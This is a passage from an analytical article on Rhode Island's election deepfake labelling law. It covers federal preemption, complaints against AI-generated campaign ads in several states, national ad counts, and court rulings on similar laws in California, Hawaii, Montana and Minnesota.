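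Mellor could have cited the commission's Advisory Opinion 2012-10, which concluded that federal law displaced New Hampshire's disclaimer rules for telephone surveys about federal candidates. If a state cannot require a federal campaign to disclose who is behind a call, it may also be unable to require one to disclose how it produced a video. Rhode Island could answer that federal law has rules on who must be named in an advertisement but none requiring an AI label, so the state's label does not conflict with federal law. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first seems slightly stronger because the federal act displaces state law whether or not the two conflict.

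States differ on whether their deepfake laws cover federal candidates. Louisiana's June 2026 law on campaign advertisements excludes them, so a fabricated video about someone running for Congress needs no label there. Oregon officials investigated a congressional candidate under their state's law. In Wisconsin, an Eau Claire resident asked the state's ethics panel to act against US Representative Derrick Van Orden over an image of his Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026). Neither case is known to have produced a ruling on whether federal law preempts the state law.

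### Complaints to officials in New York and Oregon

Rhode Island relies on candidates to enforce its law in court. New York and Oregon also let people complain to a public body, and the 2026 campaigns tested both systems.

In the New York case, the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, made a 43-second video in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park, ride bikes and talk about making the state unaffordable. The video imitates a prescription drug commercial. New York's law requires anyone who knowingly distributes "materially deceptive media" in a political communication to label it as manipulated. Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic chair, complained to the Board of Elections in August, as Kovac (2026) reported in *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*.

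Blakeman defended the video by saying that voters "like satire", which New York's law exempts, according to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*. The defense is reasonable because the drug-commercial format is plainly a joke, but a joke can still give viewers a false idea of what two politicians said to each other. In late September, Goldin (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the video names Blakeman's campaign in small text throughout but never mentions AI. The board is not known to have announced a decision.

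Under Rhode Island's law, Hochul or Mamdani would have had to sue, because Jacobs was not in the video.

In Oregon, the Secretary of State's office investigated Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted many AI-generated videos while seeking the Republican nomination in the 5th Congressional District. He lost in May. The investigation was still open on July 9, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026), and its outcome is not publicly known. In October, someone filed a complaint alleging that AI had altered a photograph in a Multnomah County campaign. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) called this "another possible test case", which suggests that the law's reach was still unsettled.

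Complaints to officials do not seem to have been any faster than the lawsuits Farzan worried about, but they have other advantages. A complaint costs little and need not come from the person depicted, while a Rhode Island candidate must pay a lawyer and risks paying the other side's as well. The low cost also makes complaints attractive as campaign publicity. In Washington, Democrats alleged that a mailer from a Republican-backed committee broke the state's AI law by showing their state Senate candidate, Michael Shepard, burning someone's pants. They wanted the mailer withdrawn, and *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law* (Santos, 2026) reported the allegation less than two weeks before the election.

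### Undisclosed advertisements nationally

The best national figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its counts rose quickly over the year:

| Count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | – | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | About 30% |
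| Through October 11, 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | Under 30% |

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the 2026 advertisements and 88% of the money. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributed this to the party's more favorable view of the technology.

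The real rate of disclosure may be lower than these figures suggest. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers followed news reports, watched for AI visuals and searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer. The last method finds only labelled advertisements, and a convincing fake with no label is easy to miss. The project calls its total an undercount.

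An advertisement without a label does not necessarily break the law, however. The count includes advertisements that used AI only for something like stock footage of a handshake, which most of the state laws do not cover. Some ran in states with no law. Others were probably too absurd to deceive anyone. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) described AI-generated advertisements in Michigan that included a fist fight between candidates.

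An advertisement from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was closer to what legislators had in mind. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. The crayon was a joke, but some viewers could easily have believed the speech was real. Ridout thought that such material could influence people even when they recognized it as AI, and a label would not prevent that.

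## The First Amendment objections and what courts have ruled

The ACLU of Rhode Island opposed the deepfake bill because it regulates political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other kind. In a March 18, 2025, letter quoted by Rhode Island PBS, the group objected that the bill seemed to treat everything that met its definition of synthetic media as deceptive or fraudulent. It also argued that letting the government regulate speech "that some might view as misleading" would undermine the "breathing space" that political debate needs.

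The idea of breathing space comes from Supreme Court decisions such as *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Court reasoned that people who fear a lawsuit over every error will also keep quiet about things that are true. It therefore required public officials who sue for defamation to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not merely that the speaker was careless.

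A person can violate the 2025 law through carelessness. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Request to Veto 25-H 5872A and 25-S 816A* (2025), sent to Governor McKee on June 27, singled out the phrase "should know", but McKee signed the bill.

In its *Testimony on 25-S 816* (2025), the ACLU of Rhode Island told senators that the only court to rule on the merits of a similar law had found it unconstitutional. The ACLU probably meant the federal court in California that temporarily blocked a deepfake law in October 2024.

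Supporters replied that the bill required only a label and made nothing a felony. This partly answers the objection, because a campaign can still publish a deepfake with a label. But the First Amendment still applies to a law without criminal penalties, and *Sullivan* was a civil suit for damages. Requiring a campaign to add a label it doesn't want also raises a separate constitutional problem.

### Which test applies?

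A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Courts presume that such a law is invalid and apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Rhode Island's law is almost certainly content-based, because a judge must consider what a recording shows, and whether it really happened, to decide whether the law applies.

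Courts often apply an easier test, called exacting scrutiny, to campaign disclosure rules. The state must show that the rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court used this test to uphold rules that made sponsors identify themselves in their advertisements. In *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which includes Rhode Island, used it to uphold the state's 2012 law on outside spending. John Marion of Common Cause cited that law as a model for the deepfake bill.

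The objection to using the easier test is that a deepfake label is compelled speech, or speech the government forces someone to make. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to state facts as well as opinions. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity.

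These tests apply even though deepfakes are false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Even deliberate lies have some protection, although governments can still punish defamation, fraud and other falsehoods that cause a specific harm. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe is much closer to defamation than a false claim about a medal is, but Rhode Island's definition also covers fakes that harm nobody.

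### California and Hawaii

In 2024 Christopher Kohls made an AI-generated parody video of Kamala Harris, and California Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal". California then enacted two laws, and Kohls challenged both, joined by the satirical website The Babylon Bee and others.

The first law, AB 2839, banned digitally altered content that falsely appeared authentic and was likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election result. Satire was lawful only if it was labeled. Almost anyone who received the banned content could sue.

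Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the challengers on August 29, 2025. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and cited the New Hampshire robocall as evidence of the danger. But it found that California had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation would fail. Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who sees it. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders could win over some voters and repel others.

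Rhode Island's law avoids several of these problems. It does not depend on whether a fake would hurt someone's electoral chances, it exempts satire from labeling, and it lets only the depicted candidate sue. Mendez suggested that California could have limited lawsuits to candidates "actually harmed" by unprotected false speech. Rhode Island's law matches that suggestion only in part, because its definition of synthetic media does not require harm.

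Mendez's ruling on the label is worse for Rhode Island. California's size rule was similar to Rhode Island's, and he found that in many cases the label would fill the whole screen. He compared it with a San Francisco labelling requirement, which an appeals court had rejected because the label would take up 20% of an advertisement. An unduly burdensome label requirement is unconstitutional even if the label is true. Mendez was writing about satire, where a label would also "kill the joke", but a label that fills the screen would spoil a serious advertisement too.

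California asked the judge to remove the size rule and keep the rest of the label provision. He refused, partly because the remaining text would have required labels on satire and on deepfakes that candidates make of themselves, but not on more harmful material. A Rhode Island court would not have that problem. The state's 2025 law has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, so the court could require a readable label of a reasonable size.

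California's second law, AB 2655, required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Challengers, including Elon Musk's company X, argued that the law violated both the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal immunity for online services. Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Rhode Island exempts online services, so its law does not raise the same issue.

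Hawaii's Act 191 was harsher than AB 2839. It criminalized distributing a realistic fake in an election advertisement with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The ban ran from February of each election year to the general election, and the law defined "advertisement" broadly enough to cover an ordinary post. The Motion Picture Association had asked legislators to exempt satire, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state's satire censorship law* (2026), but they did not.

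The Babylon Bee sued again, this time with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident. She wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green, including one in which he held a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would hold back the images rather than label them or risk a penalty. Judge Shanlyn Park held that this self-censorship gave her standing, the right to bring the case.

In its January 30 *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Act 191 failed strict scrutiny. Hawaii argued that educating voters would be less effective than a ban, but its own expert agreed that education would help people recognize deepfakes and objected mainly to the cost. The state also offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate. Its lawyer conceded that Act 191 could apply to a private message seen by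 one person, which helped persuade Judge Park that the law was far too broad.

Rhode Island's law is much narrower, but two parts of Park's reasoning would still apply to it. Hawaii argued that speakers could avoid its ban by adding a label. Park treated the label as compelled speech that required strict scrutiny, which counters the claim that a law is harmless because it only requires a label. She also objected that Act 191 had separate rules for broadcasters and other services, and Rhode Island's law makes similar distinctions.

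Park added that candidates would sue only over fakes that hurt them, so in practice the law would punish criticism but not flattery. This is even more likely in Rhode Island, where only the person depicted can sue. But defamation suits also come only from people who dislike what someone said about them, and that does not make defamation law unconstitutional.

Hawaii did not appeal. In May 2026 it agreed to pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, later updated) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the challengers. Park's order stops the state officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, while the California order on AB 2839 protects only the people and the website that sued.

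### Montana's labelling law

The Montana case is the closest to Rhode Island's situation because Montana's law mainly required a label and the challenger was a political committee. The 2025 law, SB 25, required a disclaimer on certain AI-generated political advertisements during a 60-day period. It applied to depictions of a candidate or party made with "intent to injure" their reputation or otherwise deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Violations could lead to civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

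The committee, Accountability in State Government, had sent voters mailers with AI-altered pictures of state legislators. Some pictures showed the legislators with pride flags and pronoun pins to symbolize bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump to criticize support for a higher gas tax, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May.

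The commissioner, Chris Gallus, then said he would dismiss the complaints because the mailers were satire and needed no disclaimer. Bartel's lawyer replied that this promise covered only those three complaints, as KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* reported. Judge Susan Watters let the case continue and granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026. The injunction is an early order based on the case's likely outcome, not a final ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

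According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters found that the law restricted speech based on both content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The viewpoint finding probably came from the words "intent to injure", which single out negative advertising. Rhode Island's law has no such words and requires a label even on a flattering fake. That difference helps the state but probably isn't decisive, because a law based on content alone still faces strict scrutiny, and the state would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

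The order prevents the attorney general and the commissioner from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Watters limited the order to Bartel and his committee because the Supreme Court had restricted broader injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), so other Montana campaigns still had to comply with the law.

The mailers would also be a hard case in Rhode Island. Nobody would believe that a legislator had pumped cash at a gas station, but a voter might well believe that one had worn a pronoun pin. A Rhode Island committee could call the picture satire, but the law does not define satire. No commissioner could dismiss the complaint, so the committee would have to argue that to a judge at its own expense.

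### What the rulings mean for a Rhode Island court

None of these rulings binds a court in Rhode Island, because district court decisions do not bind other courts. All three came from courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The California and Hawaii judges both relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which held that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. A federal judge in Providence would have to follow the First Circuit, including its more favorable decision on the 2012 law. A state judge would not be bound by either circuit but would probably take both seriously.

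Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, but the reasons give little indication of whether such laws are constitutional. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to grant Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, an injunction against the ban. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for urgent relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

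X challenged the Minnesota law in a separate case. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino denied X an early victory because the company had not shown the potential harm from the law that it needed for standing (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

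A challenger in Rhode Island may also have no official to sue. Challengers in California, Hawaii and Montana sued officials with power to enforce the law, but Rhode Island leaves enforcement to candidates. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court did not let abortion providers sue the Texas attorney general over a law that he had no power to enforce. For the same reason, a Rhode Island campaign might have to wait until a candidate sued it and then raise the First Amendment as a defense. Until then, cautious campaigns would keep adding labels even if the law is invalid.

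### Would the law survive?

The best argument for the law is that its label is a form of campaign disclosure. Candidates, parties and political committees already have to say who paid for their advertisements. The 2025 law also requires them to disclose whether a realistic recording of a real person is fake. It does not stop them from making any argument, and it does not apply to satirists or most private citizens. The label also gives voters more information without removing speech, which is close to what the California and Hawaii judges recommended.

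Timing strengthens the case for requiring labels. Courts usually prefer counterspeech, which means answering a falsehood with more speech, to restrictions. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, praised the Hawaii ruling for applying this principle, but he also quoted the principle's classic statement, which begins "if there be time". A candidate may not have time to answer a fake released on the last weekend of a campaign. That lack of time justifies a label in the final days much better than one three months earlier, so the 90-day window is longer than the argument supports.

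The level of scrutiny would probably decide the case. A court applying exacting scrutiny could well uphold the basic requirement for a campaign that knowingly distributes a deepfake. The law would probably fail strict scrutiny, because the General Assembly did not show that fact-checking and defamation suits were inadequate. The state could argue that defamation suits are too slow, but suits under the 2025 law could be just as slow.

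Rhode Island's law covers only political actors. It therefore doesn't apply to people like O'Brien, but a private citizen can also post an unlabeled fake that reaches every voter in the state. Mendez criticized California's label provision for singling out certain speakers in this way. Rhode Island could answer that campaigns have the most to gain from deceiving voters and are used to disclosure rules.

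Some details of the law look weak under either test, especially the size rule. The required wording is also hard to defend where it would force a campaign to blame AI falsely. The "should know" standard is another problem because it requires a candidate to prove only carelessness, although by clear and convincing evidence. A court could lessen this problem by reading "deceptive and fraudulent" as something the candidate must also prove, which would answer much of the ACLU's first objection.

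A legislature could avoid some of these problems by targeting deception instead of technology. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue for laws against specific acts such as impersonating a candidate, inventing an endorsement or lying about when and where to vote. These laws would require proof that the speaker knew the message was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. Mendez also thought California could write a narrower law about false statements on voting procedures.

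Prosecutors charged the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocall under existing laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, without needing an AI law. A jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland still prefer laws against specific conduct, but the acquittal shows that those laws need careful drafting too.

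In Rhode Island, such a law could cover a fake of the elections director announcing that a polling place had closed, and could let someone other than the director take the case to court. It could also cover a hired voice actor as well as an AI clone. A campaign that carelessly reposted a stranger's fake would face no penalty, so voters would lose some of the protection they get from the "should know" standard.
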